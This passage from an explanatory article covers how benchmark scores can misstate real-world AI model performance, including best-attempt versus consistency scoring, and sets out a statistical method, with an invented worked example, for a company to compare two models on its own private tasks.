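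Real work is also messier than most tests. Lee points out that its goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. This could explain part of the gap Naam found between METR-style extrapolations and companies' own data. The gap was 41 times at Google and somewhat smaller at OpenAI. A user who finds a model disappointing on such work may be judging it correctly, even though its score is also correct for the tasks tested.

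Some tests also give credit for a model's best attempt, while most users need the answer they get to be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how much difference this makes, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

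| How the benchmark counts a success | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| A single try at a question | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four for a family | 100% |
| Consistent success across repeated tries and variants | 86% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

Part of the drop in score when questions are repeated is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, answers the same question correctly four times in a row only 89% of the time. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, repeating them would not lower its score.

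The figures don't show how often models fail at everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues started from failures people had shared widely on social media and kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who works only with text would probably see fewer mistakes.

The exam also shows that a best-attempt score can exaggerate how good a model is and hide progress. Among 12 models from three companies, best-attempt scores ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, but consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. If a company replaced the least consistent of these models with the most consistent, its best-attempt score would rise by at most 1.5 points, but users would notice a large improvement.

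### How to measure three months of progress

An organisation can check its staff's impressions by running its own comparison. Suppose a company wants to compare Model A, released in September, with Model B, released in December, on coding, writing and pattern discovery.

The company first needs private tasks from its own work. Taking every tenth job from its records, for example, keeps staff from choosing the most memorable ones. They should select the tasks before trying Model B, and not only from those Model A has failed, because using only its failures would exaggerate the gain. For pattern discovery, the company could use faults whose causes its engineers found recently and never published, so that neither model can have read the answers.

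The company then runs both models in the same harness, with the same time and money limits for each task. Under a money limit, a cheaper model's price counts in its favor because it can do more before reaching the limit. If the company also wants to compare the products as sold, it can run each model again in its developer's own harness and report those results separately.

Each model attempts every task three times, and the company counts a success if at least two attempts succeed. This makes a lucky run less important, but it does not replace having more tasks. If the results of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.7, three runs on each of 40 tasks tell the company about as much about a model's success rate as single runs on 50 different tasks:

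(40 × 3) / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 50

Programs can check most of the code, but people have to judge the writing. Two editors independently decide whether they would send each text without rewriting it. Neither knows which model wrote which text, because knowing which model is newer could lead them to see a difference where there is none. A third editor settles disagreements. Human graders are unreliable even with clear instructions. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites an experiment in computing education in which 28 graders using the same marking scheme hardly agreed, and were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. If editors misjudge 10% of good texts and 10% of bad ones, a true difference of 20 points between the models will look like 16.

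Finally, staff write down how much they expect Model B to gain and which comparison matters most. Zhao similarly registered the main tests before running the experiments. With three separate comparisons of equally good models, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck.

These are the invented results:

| | Coding | Writing | Pattern discovery |
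|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Model A succeeded | 22 | 28 | 3 |
| Model B succeeded | 28 | 29 | 11 |
| Only Model A succeeded | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Only Model B succeeded | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Gain that staff predicted | 20 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| Measured gain | 15 points | 2.5 points | 40 points |
| Rough 95% interval | −1 to 31 | −14 to 19 | 14 to 66 |

Only the tasks on which the models differ show which is better. If a is the number that only Model A solved, b the number that only Model B solved and n the number of tasks, the margin of error is roughly:

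1.96 × √(a + b − (b − a)²/n) / n

For coding, this gives 16 points either way. Model B is probably better at coding, but if the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about 15% of the time. On pattern discovery, equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to one only about 2% of the time, so the gain there is very likely real, although 20 tasks are too few to tell a moderate improvement from a huge one.

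The staff's prediction for coding was reasonable, but they expected too much improvement in writing and too little in pattern discovery. Model B may still be better at writing, since a gain of 10 or 15 points would also fit the data.

Over all 100 tasks, Model A succeeds on 53 and Model B on 68. This 15-point gain depends on the mix of tasks, and a company that did only writing would hardly notice it. Separate results for each kind of work are more useful, but they need more tasks. With 160 coding tasks and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 23 points, enough to show that Model B was better. A company that can't collect that many in three months could add new tasks each quarter and rerun both models on the whole set.
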